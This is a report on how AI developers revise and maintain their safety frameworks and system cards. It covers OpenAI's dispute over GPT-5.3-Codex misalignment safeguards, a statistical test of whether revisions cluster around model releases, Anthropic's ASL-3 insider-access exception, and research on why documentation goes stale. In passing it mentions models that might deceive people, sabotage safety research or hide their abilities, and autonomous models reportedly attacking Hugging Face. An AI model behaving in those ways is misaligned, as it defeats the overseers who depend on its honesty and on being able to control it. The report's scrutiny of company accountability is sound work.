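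The Future of Life Institute's grades don't measure whether companies keep their promises. Anthropic's safety framework got a B-, the best of the nine grades in the institute's summary, five months after the company dropped the pledge that the panel wanted restored. A long and detailed framework can still be the best available after the company has weakened it. The institute's findings about what changed are therefore more useful than the ranking for tracking promises.

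A panel with different views might also have graded the same changes less harshly. Axios points out that the institute has long campaigned for strong action against catastrophic AI risk, and that several of the reviewers share its concerns. One of them, Sneha Revanur, founded Encode, an advocacy group whose general counsel has publicly accused OpenAI of not following its framework. Readers can still check the finding about pause pledges against the texts, which are public.

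### GPT-5.3-Codex and the meaning of "High"

OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a model for programmers, on 5 February 2026. It was the first model OpenAI rated "High" for cybersecurity under its Preparedness Framework. In *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law*, published five days later, Nolan (2026) reported an accusation from the Midas Project. The group claimed that the framework required safeguards against misalignment for a model with this rating, to stop it from deceiving people, sabotaging safety research or hiding its abilities. OpenAI didn't appear to have put these safeguards in place.

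OpenAI's *Cyber Safety* describes other safeguards the company had introduced. OpenAI trained the model to refuse clearly malicious requests, such as ones to steal credentials, and its monitors sent suspicious traffic to a less capable model. These measures deal mainly with people who misuse the model, whereas the Midas Project was asking about a model that misbehaves by itself.

OpenAI replied that the group had misread the framework. It said the extra safeguards were necessary only when high cyber ability occurred "in conjunction with" long-range autonomy, the ability to work independently for long periods. It conceded that the framework's wording was "ambiguous" and said it had clarified the point in the model's system card. A spokesperson told Nolan that the model "did not demonstrate long-range autonomy capabilities" in proxy tests and that internal experts agreed. The company said it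 was "confident in our compliance" with California's law, which requires large developers to follow their published frameworks.

The Midas Project questioned the evidence about autonomy, since an earlier and less advanced OpenAI model had already topped benchmarks for completing tasks independently. OpenAI acknowledged that it had no definitive test. Nathan Calvin, Encode's general counsel, thought that the framework was unambiguous and that OpenAI should have followed or updated it before the release.

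OpenAI may well have intended the narrower meaning all along, but someone who had read only the framework couldn't have known this before launch. The company published its interpretation in the system card for the first model that benefited from it. A dated correction to the framework before the release would have avoided much of the argument. Clarifying the rule in a system card leaves the framework's text unchanged, so comparing old and new versions of the framework wouldn't reveal the clarification.

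California's attorney general would neither confirm nor deny an investigation. The accusation remains unproven, but the July attack on Hugging Face made the disagreement more serious.

The models behind the attack reportedly operated independently for days. Tyler Johnston, founder of the Midas Project, argued that they plainly had long-range autonomy and asked where the safeguards were. Their behaviour can't settle whether GPT-5.3-Codex had the same ability in February. But OpenAI had also rated one of them, GPT-5.6 Sol, "High" for cybersecurity. If that model had long-range autonomy, then even on OpenAI's own reading it needed the safeguards.

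Several experts told Nolan that the attack might also have crossed the framework's higher threshold, "Critical". A model can reach that level by devising and carrying out a new kind of attack on a well-defended target given only a general goal, or by finding and exploiting unknown flaws "of all severity levels" in many well-defended systems. Johnston thought the models had reached it on a plain reading, but he acknowledged that the flaws they exploited might not have been severe enough to meet the second test.

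OpenAI promised to "halt further development" at the "Critical" level until it had specified safeguards and security standards for that level. Read literally, this requires the company to specify these measures before it resumes work, but not to put them in place. OpenAI didn't answer Nolan's questions about whether the models had reached the threshold. In August it paused part of its training for two weeks, and on 1 September it named GPT-6 Astra as its first model at the "Critical" level.

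OpenAI's two-week pause is weak evidence against the claim that no company can stop alone. OpenAI stopped some work without waiting for its competitors, but the pause was much shorter than the open-ended one Anthropic had once promised.

### The promises of September 2026

Companies made new promises that autumn. On 12 September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published the essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*. The news agency ANI reported that Anthropic had committed to embedding outside evaluators in the company, whatever its competitors did. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, pledged to match this. Amodei also called for coordination across the industry and between governments, which no single company could promise to deliver.

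On 29 September, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed an accord with President Trump at the White House. According to the Associated Press and Forbes, it covers internal controls, an external auditor and a committee of each company's board. NDTV Profit described the accord as voluntary and legally unenforceable, though Trump called it "morally binding". He said he would name someone to oversee it, and on 4 October he chose Jay Clayton to lead a new "Super Intelligence Force".

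By early October there were two pledges and a signed accord, all less than a month old, so it was too soon to call any of them broken. None seems to have come with a public deadline for the evaluators or auditors to start work. Without a deadline, a company can say for years that its evaluators are on the way. Mistral can be shown to be late with its framework because the Seoul commitments set a date. Anthropic and OpenAI could fix this problem by publishing who their evaluators are, what they may inspect, whether they can publish criticism without the company's approval, and when they start.

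## Whether safety updates cluster around model releases

If companies update their safety documents mainly when they launch models, the documents will be most accurate on launch day and become less accurate until the next launch. Evidence of this pattern can come from when companies revise their safety frameworks, safety pages and old system cards, since they could do that at any time. New system cards can't show whether the pattern exists, because companies write them for launches.

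### Documents due at launch

Developers report most of their own test results when they release a model. *Who Evaluates AI's Social Impacts?* (2025) found that they reported 1,302 results on their models' social effects (87 percent) at release and 191 (13 percent) later. The later reports tended to be more comprehensive, but many people may already have been using the models by then.

Reporting at launch is convenient for developers, but it can leave out models that they use only internally. *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (2026) points out that a company may use a model for its own AI research that is not tied to any release, so no system card would mention it. Anthropic publishes its Risk Reports on a schedule, and they cover some of these models.

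Several launch documents came late in 2025, and one never came.

| Model | Release | Card | Lag in days |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI Deep Research | 2 February 2025 | 25 February 2025 | 23 |
| Google Gemini 2.5 Pro | 25 March 2025 | 16 April 2025 | 22 |
| OpenAI GPT-4.1 | 14 April 2025 | None | – |
| xAI Grok 4 | 9 July 2025 | 20 August 2025 | 42 |
| OpenAI GPT-5.3-Codex | 5 February 2026 | 5 February 2026 | 0 |
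| xAI Grok 4.6 | 12 August 2026 | 12 August 2026 | 0 |

OpenAI first offered Deep Research only to subscribers on its most expensive plan. It published the card on the day it extended the product to cheaper plans.

Google told TechCrunch that it had not yet published a model card for Gemini 2.5 Pro because the release was "experimental", and that a card would follow when the model became generally available. On 2 April, a spokesperson told Fortune that Google had tested the model before release and that a report was "forthcoming". A week later there was still no report, according to *Google's latest AI model is missing a key safety report* (Nolan and Kahn, 2025). In 2023, Google had promised the White House a report for every major public release more powerful than the existing state of the art. The passages of that promise that Nolan and Kahn quote make no exception for experimental releases,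 and Google was advertising the model as its most capable yet.

OpenAI told TechCrunch that GPT-4.1 wouldn't get a system card because it was "not a frontier model." This explanation is better, because the 2023 promise covered only models that went beyond the state of the art. But this reasoning lets the company decide which of its models need a card, and readers can't check that decision without the test results a card would contain.

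xAI gave no explanation. It did not answer questions about whether a card for Grok 4 existed, according to Nolan (2025), in *Elon Musk released xAI’s Grok 4 without any safety reports*. Dan Hendrycks, who advises the company on safety, said it had tested the model for dangerous capabilities, but he gave no results. Samuel Marks, a researcher at Anthropic, called the missing report "reckless" and wondered whether the tests would have shown that the model needed more safeguards.

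The two 2026 cards in the table came out on launch day, but updates to existing models are harder to judge than launches. *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments* describes Google's update of 12 February 2026 to Deep Think, a mode in which Gemini 3 reasons for longer. The updated mode scored 84.6 percent on ARC-AGI-2, a test of abstract reasoning, compared with 31.1 percent for Gemini 3 Pro. Some of that gap probably comes from the extra reasoning time. Google promises in its framework to run new safety evaluations when an update brings meaningful new capabilities, so whether it must run them depends on how it interprets "meaningful".

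### When safety frameworks change

No published study seems to have tested whether companies revise their safety frameworks closer to model releases than they would by chance. Zhu dates every public version but doesn't compare those dates with release dates.

The next table makes that comparison for the nine revisions that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and xAI published up to the end of 2025. It leaves out each company's first version. A major release here means a new leading model, so small models such as Claude Haiku don't count.

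| Revision | Date | Nearest major release | Days from revision to release |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic 2.0 | 15 October 2024 | Upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet, 22 October | 7 |
| Anthropic 2.1 | 31 March 2025 | Claude 3.7 Sonnet, 24 February | −35 |
| Anthropic 2.2 | 14 May 2025 | Claude Opus 4, 22 May | 8 |
| OpenAI 2 | 15 April 2025 | o3 and o4-mini, 16 April | 1 |
| DeepMind 2.0 | 4 February 2025 | Gemini 2.0 Pro, 5 February | 1 |
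| DeepMind 3.0 | 22 September 2025 | Gemini 2.5 Deep Think, 1 August | −52 |
| xAI second draft | 20 February 2025 | Grok 3, 17 February | −3 |
| xAI August version | 20 August 2025 | Grok 4 Fast, 19 September | 30 |
| xAI December version | 30 December 2025 | Grok 4.1, 17 November | −43 |

Four of the nine revisions came within a week of a release, and a fifth came eight days from one. Four of those five came before the release, which fits with companies preparing their rules for a new model.

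The link is clearest for OpenAI, which identified its card for o3 and o4-mini as the first under the new framework. This is better evidence than the dates alone because OpenAI itself connected the revision to the launch. xAI's August version appeared six weeks after Grok 4 but has the same date as that model's late card, so xAI may have prepared the two documents together. Counting only the time between an update and the nearest release would miss this possible connection.

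The four companies published seven more revisions between February and July 2026: five from Anthropic (24 February, 2 April, 29 April, 26 May and 8 July), one from DeepMind (17 April) and one from xAI (30 June). These are less useful for a test of timing because Anthropic was by then releasing a model every month or so, and some of its models went only to selected organisations, so it is unclear what should count as a release.

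### How many would fall near a release by chance

A company that launches models often will revise its framework near a launch quite often even if it pays no attention to the launch schedule. Suppose releases come every g days and a revision counts as near one if it falls within w days on either side. Each release then has a window of 2w + 1 days, including the release day itself. As long as the windows don't overlap, a revision on a random date falls inside one with probability

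p = (2w + 1) / g

The chance that at least k of n independent revisions fall inside a window is the sum, for every j from k to n, of

C(n, j) × p^j × (1 − p)^(n − j)

where C(n, j) is the number of ways to choose j revisions out of n.

Suppose six of nine revisions fall within seven days before or after a release, a 15-day window that includes the release day. If releases come every 45 days, a randomly timed revision has a one in three chance of falling in that window, and at least six of nine would do so by chance about 4 percent of the time. If releases come every 30 days, each revision's chance rises to one half, and at least six would fall in the window about 25 percent of the time. The same six revisions are therefore fairly good evidence of clustering when releases are 45 days apart, but almost none when they are 30 days apart.

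For the real dates, the four companies made 21 major releases between 1 October 2024 and 31 December 2025:

- Anthropic made six: the upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Claude 4, Opus 4.1, Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5.
- OpenAI made six: o1, GPT-4.5, o3 with o4-mini, GPT-5, GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2.
- Google made five: Gemini 2.0 Flash, 2.0 Pro, 2.5 Pro, 2.5 Deep Think and 3 Pro.
- xAI made four: Grok 3, Grok 4, Grok 4 Fast and Grok 4.1.

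The period is 457 days long, and each company made a major release about every 87 days on average. A revision made on a random day would therefore have a 15/87 chance, or about 0.17, of falling within seven days before or after a release. At that rate, we would expect one or two of the nine revisions to fall near a release, but four did. Four or more would do so by chance about 5 percent of the time.

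This result depends on which releases are counted and how wide the window is. Google called Gemini 2.0 Pro experimental at release, so an analyst could reasonably leave it off the list. That leaves three revisions near a release, which would happen by chance about 17 percent of the time. Keeping the model on the list but widening the window to eight days adds Anthropic's May 2025 revision, and the probability falls to about 2 percent. An analyst who chose the window after looking at the dates could therefore get either answer.

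The list of releases matters as much as the window. Including small models and minor updates would put more revisions near a release, but it would also raise the number expected by chance. The windows could also overlap. OpenAI released GPT-4.1 two days before o3, so their seven-day windows share 13 days, and the formula would count those days twice. A fair test would fix the list and the window in advance.

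The calculation also gives a tiny revision the same weight as a complete rewrite. For example, xAI's second draft is one of the four revisions near a release, but Zhu found only one material change in it.

There is even less evidence about updates to safety pages and old cards. OpenAI edited the web page for its GPT-5 card a year after the model launched, while xAI corrected old cards when it launched Grok 4.1, but a few examples like these can't establish a pattern. Counting changelog entries wouldn't help much, because companies record launches more reliably than changes to existing models, so updates would look more clustered around launches than they are.

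### Anthropic's security rule and Claude Opus 4

Dates also can't show why a company changed its rules just before a launch. Anthropic's May 2025 revision led to a public argument about the company's reasons for the timing.

Anthropic's policy grouped safeguards into levels. The third, ASL-3, applied once the company could no longer rule out that a model would substantially help amateurs make weapons such as biological ones. It required security against theft of the model's weights, including theft by Anthropic's own employees. On 14 May, version 2.2 of the policy made an exception for employees who had access to "systems that process model weights". Eight days later, Anthropic released Claude Opus 4, its first model with ASL-3 protections.

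Anthropic called the change minor, listed it on its policy page and published a redline. Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, objected the day after the launch, pointing out that Anthropic hadn't explained which systems it meant or how many employees could access them. If the phrase covered anyone who worked with the weights other than through a tightly restricted interface, the exception might apply to a large share of the staff. It might also weaken protection against outsiders, because criminals often break in by taking over an employee's account.

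Anthropic argued that stolen weights contributed little to the dangers ASL-3 was meant to address. Greenblatt disagreed, arguing that someone might steal a model for commercial reasons and it could then spread to people with worse intentions. A stolen model that could do the work of a junior AI researcher, another of the policy's thresholds, might also help a less careful developer catch up. And ASL-3 security would have to be good enough for all later models, which might be far more capable than Opus 4, until one reached the next level.

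Greenblatt was also suspicious of the timing. The policy required ASL-3 security as soon as Anthropic decided that it couldn't rule out the danger. If the company's security met the new standard but not the old one, Anthropic might have been breaking its own policy before the revision. Greenblatt acknowledged that there could be innocent explanations, such as Anthropic meeting the old standard with temporary measures that were too expensive to keep up, or making its decision about the model only after changing the rule. He thought the immediate danger was fairly low, and he praised Anthropic for making its changes easy to see.

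Another commenter replied that a late change can still be a fair judgement. When nobody understands a risk well in advance, a company will learn the most as the important decision approaches, and may reasonably conclude that its earlier rule was too strict. Even a company with unbiased judgement would therefore sometimes loosen a rule just before a launch, though the commenter conceded that biased judgement would look the same from outside.

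Greenblatt answered that companies publish safety policies partly so that people can criticise them and press for better ones before the company has to apply them, and a last-minute change leaves no time for that. He didn't rule out last-minute changes, but he thought outsiders should be wary of them, especially when the company doesn't explain them. The other commenter was fairly sympathetic and suggested a short period for public comment before a change takes effect.

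Greenblatt's position is more persuasive for changes that loosen a rule. Anthropic knew how close the launch was and most readers did not, so it was much better placed to explain the timing, and a sentence or two would have been enough.

### Deadlines, laws and incidents

The busiest period for publishing safety frameworks came around a deadline accepted in Seoul and had little to do with any company's launches. Of the twelve developers in Zhu's study, eight published a version between 3 and 17 February 2025, six of them by the 10 February deadline. Those six versions included DeepMind's second and xAI's first draft.

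This weakens the case for clustering around releases. Two of the four revisions that fell within a week of a release, DeepMind's second version and xAI's second draft, also date from that month. Without them, two of the remaining seven revisions fell within a week of a release, and at least two would do so by chance about 35 percent of the time.

A new law is the most likely explanation for another of the dates. xAI published the December version of its framework on 30 December 2025, six weeks after its last major release and two days before California's law on frontier AI took effect. The law requires large developers to publish a "frontier AI framework", and xAI changed the document's title from "Risk Management Framework" to one beginning "Frontier Artificial Intelligence". Anthropic had published the first version of its separate compliance framework eleven days earlier. xAI gave no reason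 for its revision, but the date and the new title are strong circumstantial evidence that the law prompted it.

xAI's next version came exactly six months later, on 30 June 2026. It refers to "systemic risk", a term from the European Union's AI rules, so the law may have influenced that version too. The effect on the contents was very different. The December version changed only four existing commitments and strengthened three of them, while the June version weakened or removed 24 of the 34 it changed. A law can explain why a company revised its framework that month without explaining whether the new text is stricter.

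Incidents can prompt quick changes, though often to something other than the framework. In July 2025, an earlier version of Grok praised Hitler. After launching Grok 4, xAI found similar problems in the new model, changed its system prompt and published the details on GitHub, a site for sharing code. It had done this by 17 July, when Nolan reported on the missing system card. The card came out more than a month later.

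OpenAI responded more broadly to the attack on Hugging Face in July 2026. Axios reported in August that the company would rewrite its safety rules because of the attack, but in September the latest Preparedness Framework Zhu could find was still the April 2025 version. OpenAI was preparing to launch GPT-6 Astra during the same weeks. If a new framework had appeared then, anyone going by a count of days would have attributed it to the launch, even though the company had already given the attack as the reason.

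A revision can also take so long that its publication date reveals little about its cause. The person who led Anthropic's February 2026 rewrite says in *responsible scaling policy v3* that they had been pushing for the change for about a year. In their view, neither a sudden rise in the danger from current models nor a recent loss of hope for regulation prompted it. Anthropic released several models during that year, so one was bound to be fairly close to the final date. These are the author's own reasons, and others at Anthropic may have had different ones.

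*Evaluating AI Providers’ Frontier Safety Frameworks* adds that a change in a public framework may not reflect any change inside the company. A developer could tighten its procedures in March and simplify the public description in September, in which case the new version's date would mark only the edit to the description.

### Studies of privacy and bug-bounty policies

Two studies of other AI company policies covered several years of changes, but neither tested for clustering against what chance would produce.

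*A Longitudinal Measurement of Privacy Policy Evolution for Large Language Models* (Tao, Pan and colleagues, 2025) compares 74 versions of AI companies' privacy policies with 18 events, including product launches and regulatory actions. Companies often changed their policies around the time of a launch. Mistral, for instance, had stated in its policy that it did not collect private or customer data. When it launched a product in December 2023, it replaced this statement with a description of the data it collects.

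Responses to regulators usually took longer. OpenAI added information about its legal grounds for using data a month after Italy banned ChatGPT in March 2023. xAI added a section for European users almost three months after the Irish data protection authority went to court over the use of personal data to train Grok. President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI had little visible effect on privacy policies, perhaps because it mostly addressed federal agencies.

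In the study's abstract, Tao and colleagues call launches and regulation "the primary drivers" of change, but their evidence doesn't support a claim that strong. In the body of the paper, they describe the matches as correlations. They chose the events by hand, didn't try to list every launch, and didn't calculate how many matches would occur by chance. OpenAI alone had 22 versions in a little over four years, so some were almost certain to fall near a launch.

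Privacy policy updates are also more likely than safety framework updates to cluster around releases. A new product often collects new kinds of data, so the old policy becomes wrong on launch day unless the company changes it. A safety framework already covers future models, so it may need no change when one is released.

Piao, Li and Woods (2025), in *Abuse Risks are Often Inherent to Product Features*, studied companies' policies on which security flaws they want outside researchers to report and whether they pay for the reports. They found 205 AI-related changes at 46 companies between 2018 and 2025. They don't report what came before each change, so the study can't show whether companies were reacting to launches, incidents or something else.

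Piao and colleagues compared the overall timing of the policies with 320 AI incidents and with academic research, and found that the policies generally came later. Researchers showed in 2016 that an attacker could copy a model by questioning it repeatedly, but no company explicitly invited reports of such attacks until Google and Microsoft did in 2023. The delay was much shorter for prompt injection, in which hidden instructions take control of a model. Piao and colleagues caution that a late change doesn't prove neglect, because companies may already have accepted such reports under their general rules or dealt with the problem internally.

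## Why upkeep is neglected inside companies

Most of the evidence about why AI documents go out of date comes from interviews with people who build and document AI systems. Hardly any of this research deals with system cards or safety frameworks at the largest developers. *What We Know about Responsible AI Practices in Industry* (Deng, Balayn and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 161 studies of people in the industry, published up to August 2025. Of these, 106 used interviews as their main method, with about 27 participants on average, and only two ran controlled experiments. Such studies are good at identifying obstacles, but they can't show how much each one matters. Only nine of the studies included participants from Asia, so they also reveal little about companies such as DeepSeek.

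### Launches have deadlines and owners

Somebody at Calder had to finish the system card by 1 March for Tern's launch. But no launch depended on correcting the scoring error an engineer found in June, and the correction may not have been anyone's job.

Chang and Custis (2022), in *Understanding Implementation Challenges in Machine Learning Documentation*, interviewed 24 practitioners at large technology companies, AI platform companies and consultancies. They chose people whose work involved documentation, so the interviewees probably value it more than most of their colleagues do. Even so, some engineers said they would rather spend the time on technical projects, because documentation did not affect their performance reviews or promotions. Some companies dealt with this by requiring documents for the review before a launch. This is a sensible way to get a first version written, but it puts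 no pressure on anyone to update the documents after the launch.

Ali, Christin and colleagues (2023), in *Walking the Walk of AI Ethics*, found that product launches took priority over ethics work. They interviewed 25 people, 21 of whom worked on AI ethics or had studied or advised on it. Product managers controlled the time and money, and senior managers set launch dates partly to beat investors' expectations. One interviewee found product teams friendly but described their attitude as "We don't have time for this, we have to get to launch."

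That evidence concerns ethics work before a launch, not the upkeep of documents after it. Upkeep may be even harder to find time for once managers have moved on to the next product, or a team may have more time for it once the launch rush is over.

Deng and colleagues report that it is often unclear who is responsible for documentation, though some practitioners now have it in their performance targets. If clear responsibility matters, those practitioners' documents should be more up to date than their colleagues', which a researcher could check. Anthropic's Risk Reports have due dates and have so far appeared on time, which is some evidence that deadlines matter too. But several system cards came out weeks after their models in 2025, so a launch date doesn't guarantee that even the first version will be on time.

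### Authors move to the next model

The people who know most about a model are often the ones a company needs to work on the next one. One of Chang and Custis' interviewees described a model that changed many times within a few months. Its owner then left the company, and the remaining staff found its documentation difficult to update. Another interviewee said that nobody else knew about the model a departed colleague had developed. The problem was worst at large companies and for older models.

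Authors also have little personal reason to write things down for a successor. A person leading documentation work at a large company summed up authors' attitude to knowledge they already have as "why do I have to take the time to write it?"

An incomplete first version makes upkeep harder. In *Aspirations and Practice of ML Model Documentation*, Bhat, Coursey and colleagues (2022) checked 132 model documents for 22 types of information and found that 18 of the types appeared in fewer than half. Only 32 percent covered situations in which people should not use the model. Someone who takes over a document without knowing how its original author tested the model will have trouble telling whether a new finding contradicts it. Bhat and colleagues looked at each document only once, so they could not measure whether it had become outdated.

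These studies mostly concern ordinary business models with one or two owners. A system card has many contributors, so one person leaving should matter less, but much of the team may move to the next model together.

Moving on to a new model can also help with upkeep. While testing Grok 4.1, xAI discovered that its earlier refusal results came from English prompts alone. People who run the same tests on a new model are well placed to notice errors in the old results, but they will probably put the correction in the document they are already writing for the new model, as xAI did.

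### Knowledge is split across teams

Tern's system card can become wrong without anyone deciding not to update it. The staff who loosened Tern's chemistry filter in May may never have read the card, and the people who wrote it may not have heard about the change.

Nahar, Zhou and colleagues (2022) interviewed 45 practitioners at 28 organisations for *Collaboration Challenges in Building ML-Enabled Systems* and found that most problems between teams concerned communication, documentation, engineering and process. According to Bhat and colleagues, incomplete and outdated documentation was a major concern in that study. One of Chang and Custis' interviewees had to ask several people to find out one thing about a single feature in a dataset. Partnership on AI warned in *ABOUT ML v0 Draft Chapter 3* (2021) that companies would struggle to fund and staff documentation unless teams at several levels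 agreed it was a priority.

These teams may get no alert when a document becomes wrong. Nirujan, Paudel and Ginde (2026), in *Operationalizing Responsible AI in MLOps and ML Production*, note that a model's performance can decline while the usual measures of system health, such as memory use, stay normal. They reviewed 44 studies of tools and procedures for responsible AI and found that most dealt with an isolated part of the work. Few connected a running model's behavior to the records about it and the people responsible. At a company with such tools, one team could watch Tern's refusal rate fall without anyone else learning that the figure in the card was out of date.

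Anthropic's February 2026 Risk Report looks like an example of this from a leading developer. The people assessing the risk overlooked the contractor platforms that had no biological weapons filters, although somebody had presumably configured those platforms. The example doesn't show how the information got lost.

Not every gap arises because different people hold different parts of the information. When xAI corrected four results in its Grok 4.6 card, it left the old figures out of the changelog, even though they were in the version it was replacing.

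### Safety staff leave or change teams

Ali and colleagues found that reorganisations disrupted ethics work. Staff lost access to what earlier teams had learned. They also lost personal relationships, which they depended on because they had little formal authority. One intern had three managers in three months and couldn't find out which projects other people had already tried.

The best-known case at an AI developer is OpenAI's Superalignment team, which studied how to control AI systems much more capable than people. OpenAI dissolved it in May 2024, less than a year after announcing it. Jan Leike, one of its two leaders, had just resigned and wrote on X that "safety culture and processes have taken a backseat to shiny products". That July, OpenAI moved Aleksander Madry, the first head of its Preparedness team, to other work. At the end of 2025 it was advertising for a new head of preparedness.

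Leike saw OpenAI from the inside, but he was describing its priorities rather than how it maintained its documents. The company continued to update them after he left, publishing a new Preparedness Framework in April 2025 and the GPT-5 addendum, which included unflattering scores for the August model, that October. The documents might have been better if the earlier teams had stayed, or other people might have maintained them all along. Finding out would require knowing who was responsible for each document before and after a reorganisation.

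### Corrections have a cost

If Calder changes 97 percent to 91 percent and dates the correction, the card becomes a public record that the company advertised the wrong figure for more than three months. A customer who relied on that figure might complain, a journalist might write about it, and a lawyer might advise the company to say as little as possible. Leaving the card alone has no consequences for Calder unless somebody finds the error.

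This explanation is plausible, but the practitioner studies provide little direct evidence for it. Chang and Custis found that companies hesitated to be open because they guard the details of how their models work. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) also describes many safety and security details as legitimately confidential. Both findings help explain why a company might publish less, but not why it would leave a published number uncorrected, since replacing 97 with 91 reveals no trade secret.

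The evidence of risk to individuals is better. One of Ali and colleagues' interviewees had started his company's AI ethics work and later left. He realised that if a problem surfaced around a launch, he would be the one to see it and would "basically need to be the whistle-blower", with no protection. An engineer who finds an error in a card that her own managers approved faces a milder version of the same risk.

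Companies sometimes publish embarrassing corrections. Anthropic raised its February risk rating after discovering the missing filters, and it publicly blamed its own system prompt for making Claude Code worse. Embarrassment therefore doesn't always prevent a correction, but outsiders can't tell how often it does, because they never see the corrections that a company decides not to publish.

### Competition leaves less time

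A company racing its rivals may release models faster than its staff can document them. Bhat and colleagues think that teams often sacrifice documentation to reach the market quickly, but they did not measure this. *Blueprints of Trust* (2025), which proposes a new kind of system card, raises the possibility that engineers see keeping cards up to date as an obstacle to rapid innovation.

In interviews with Chang and Custis, the founder of one startup called documentation a "luxury", and the chief technology officer of another said that if he proposed hiring a risk manager, his board would tell him to hire another data scientist or add features instead. Deng and colleagues report that practitioners find documents hard to maintain when models change quickly. Brundage and colleagues warn that an accurate assessment of an AI system can become misleading in some respects within days or weeks,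 so upkeep may be too much work for a few people to do by hand.

Competition can also encourage documentation. Some of Chang and Custis' interviewees thought documentation helped them win customers' trust. In Bhat and colleagues' sample, companies' model cards tended to cover more than those on Hugging Face, where many authors have nothing to sell. So commercial pressure doesn't always make documents worse, at least when companies first publish them.

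Reports from leading developers mostly concern testing. In April 2025, the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had given staff and outside testers just days to evaluate its newest models, compared with several months for earlier ones. OpenAI replied that it had made its testing more efficient, partly through automation. Anthropic lengthened its testing interval in 2024, partly to avoid rushed tests.

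Shorter testing could leave a company with more errors to correct later, which would make upkeep more important. But how long a company tests a model doesn't determine whether it keeps the model card current after release. To show that competition causes neglect, a researcher would need to find that companies update old documents less often when their rivals are releasing more models. Competition also can't explain why a company that is already revising a safety framework leaves half the changes out of its changelog.

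### Structural secrecy and decoupling

Two theories from the study of organisations try to explain such omissions. Zhu tested them against changes in safety frameworks.

The sociologist Diane Vaughan developed the idea of structural secrecy to explain NASA's decision to launch the space shuttle Challenger, which broke apart in 1986. In an organisation of specialists, each group sees its own small departures from the rules, and nobody sees how they add up. On this theory, people writing a safety framework's changelog would list the changes they had in mind and miss the others. Favourable changes should then be missing about as often as unfavourable ones.

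An organisation can show outsiders one set of policies while its daily work follows other pressures. Zhu calls this decoupling, a concept taken from John Meyer and Brian Rowan and from Nils Brunsson. Ali and colleagues give the example of a school principal who introduces a policy but rarely visits classrooms to see whether teachers follow it. An organisation can also follow a policy faithfully without achieving its purpose. Calder might edit its safety page every month, for example, without giving readers any new information about Tern. If companies use their frameworks to look responsible, they will probably describe new safeguards clearly and say less about the ones they loosen.

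Zhu thinks each theory explains part of the data. Developers often named a group of commitments without saying what had happened to each one, which fits structural secrecy because people tend to remember a revision by its themes. But on the strict reading, developers were silent about weakened commitments more often than about strengthened ones (70 versus 52 percent), which fits decoupling.

The lenient reading considerably weakens the case for decoupling, because it shows almost no difference (33 against 30 percent). If companies were hiding unfavourable changes, the simplest way would be to leave them out. The vaguer descriptions of weakenings could still be decoupling. Meyer and Rowan, as Ali and colleagues quote them, expected organisations to keep their goals "ambiguous and vacuous", and a phrase such as "adjusting the update cadence" is ambiguous. But Zhu's coders agreed least on whether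 an announcement was clear or unclear.

The strict result also depends heavily on one company. In Google DeepMind's two revisions, all 23 weakenings were silent on the strict reading, compared with 6 of 17 strengthenings. For the other five developers together, 107 of 164 weakenings (65 percent) and 22 of 37 strengthenings (59 percent) were silent, a gap that could easily be due to chance. Weakenings were still silent more often than strengthenings in five of those developers' six revisions, but most contained only a few strengthenings.

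Structural secrecy therefore fits the omissions better, while the vague descriptions weakly support decoupling. But structural secrecy doesn't easily explain why Anthropic's prose summary of its April 2026 revision left out one of the five material changes, since the company had a complete redline. Evidently, people can have every change in front of them and still not report them all.

Neither theory has been properly tested. Zhu compared documents with other documents, whereas decoupling is about the difference between documents and what people do. Internal drafts would help distinguish the explanations. If the people who wrote a changelog never had a full list of changes, that would support structural secrecy. If they had one and mostly cut the unfavourable items, that would support decoupling or deliberate concealment.

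### When leaving a document alone is reasonable

Some apparent neglect might be a careful company's choice. For example, a company has good reason to keep the original text of an old system card, because the card is a record from a particular date, but that doesn't justify leaving out a link to a known correction.

Companies should also change their safety policies as they learn more. A rule written in 2023 may require a test that no longer measures anything useful. Dropping the rule will count as a weakening in a study like Zhu's, even if the company replaces it with something better elsewhere.

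The best defence of neglect is that safety staff have limited time and may do more good by testing the next model. If the new model is more dangerous and will soon replace the old one, a week spent testing it could easily be worth more than a week spent retesting the old one. Retesting an old model against every new attack would take so much work that nobody could reasonably expect a company to do it indefinitely.

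This argument is weaker when people keep using the old model. In August 2022, people were downloading a version of BERT, a language model Google released in 2018, more than 22 million times a month, according to Bhat and colleagues. The number of people still using a model is therefore a better guide than its age to how much attention its documents should get.

The argument also applies only to upkeep that takes a lot of work. Once Calder's engineer had found the scoring error, adding a dated line to Tern's card would have taken a few minutes. *Blueprints of Trust* proposes reducing the work further by having software generate system cards whenever a company builds and deploys a model. Software could fill in the snapshot's name and latest scores, though somebody would still have to judge whether a looser filter made the card's conclusions wrong. Nirujan and colleagues found that researchers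 had proposed many such tools but tested few in realistic conditions, so it is unclear how well the tools would work in practice.

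## How outsiders track changes

When a company doesn't announce a change, outsiders can find it only if they have kept their own records. Some save copies of the company's documents and compare them. Others send a model the same prompts repeatedly and compare its answers.

### Comparing saved copies

Suppose a watchdog was monitoring Calder's safety framework when version 1.3 replaced version 1.2 in July. Its software would save the framework's web page every twelve hours and extract the text, leaving out menus and footers, which change often and have nothing to do with the policy. It would then compare the text with the previous copy and mark every difference. In July it might have marked nine: a new version number, a new date, six corrected commas and the change from three months to six.

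Someone then has to decide which of the nine differences matter. Clear rules can make these decisions fairly consistent, since the models that rechecked Zhu's coding almost always agreed with Zhu on which changes were material. The watchdog then publishes the old and new wording with the dates of both copies. This method also catches files that a company replaces without changing the version label, because the software compares the text itself.

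### Four trackers

The Midas Project runs Watchtower, a dashboard that covers changes to AI companies' safety policies and apparent violations of them, according to *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments*. Open Terms Archive saves the terms and policies of online services and has a collection for generative AI. ConductAtlas' *AI governance observatory* is free to browse, but the company charges for alerts. Zach Stein-Perlman launched AI Lab Watch in April 2024 to score companies against a list of actions he thought they should take. In *Introducing AI Lab Watch*, he described it as unfunded and "just me".

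| Tracker | Coverage | What it adds to the raw text | Latest sign of upkeep |
|---|---|---|---|
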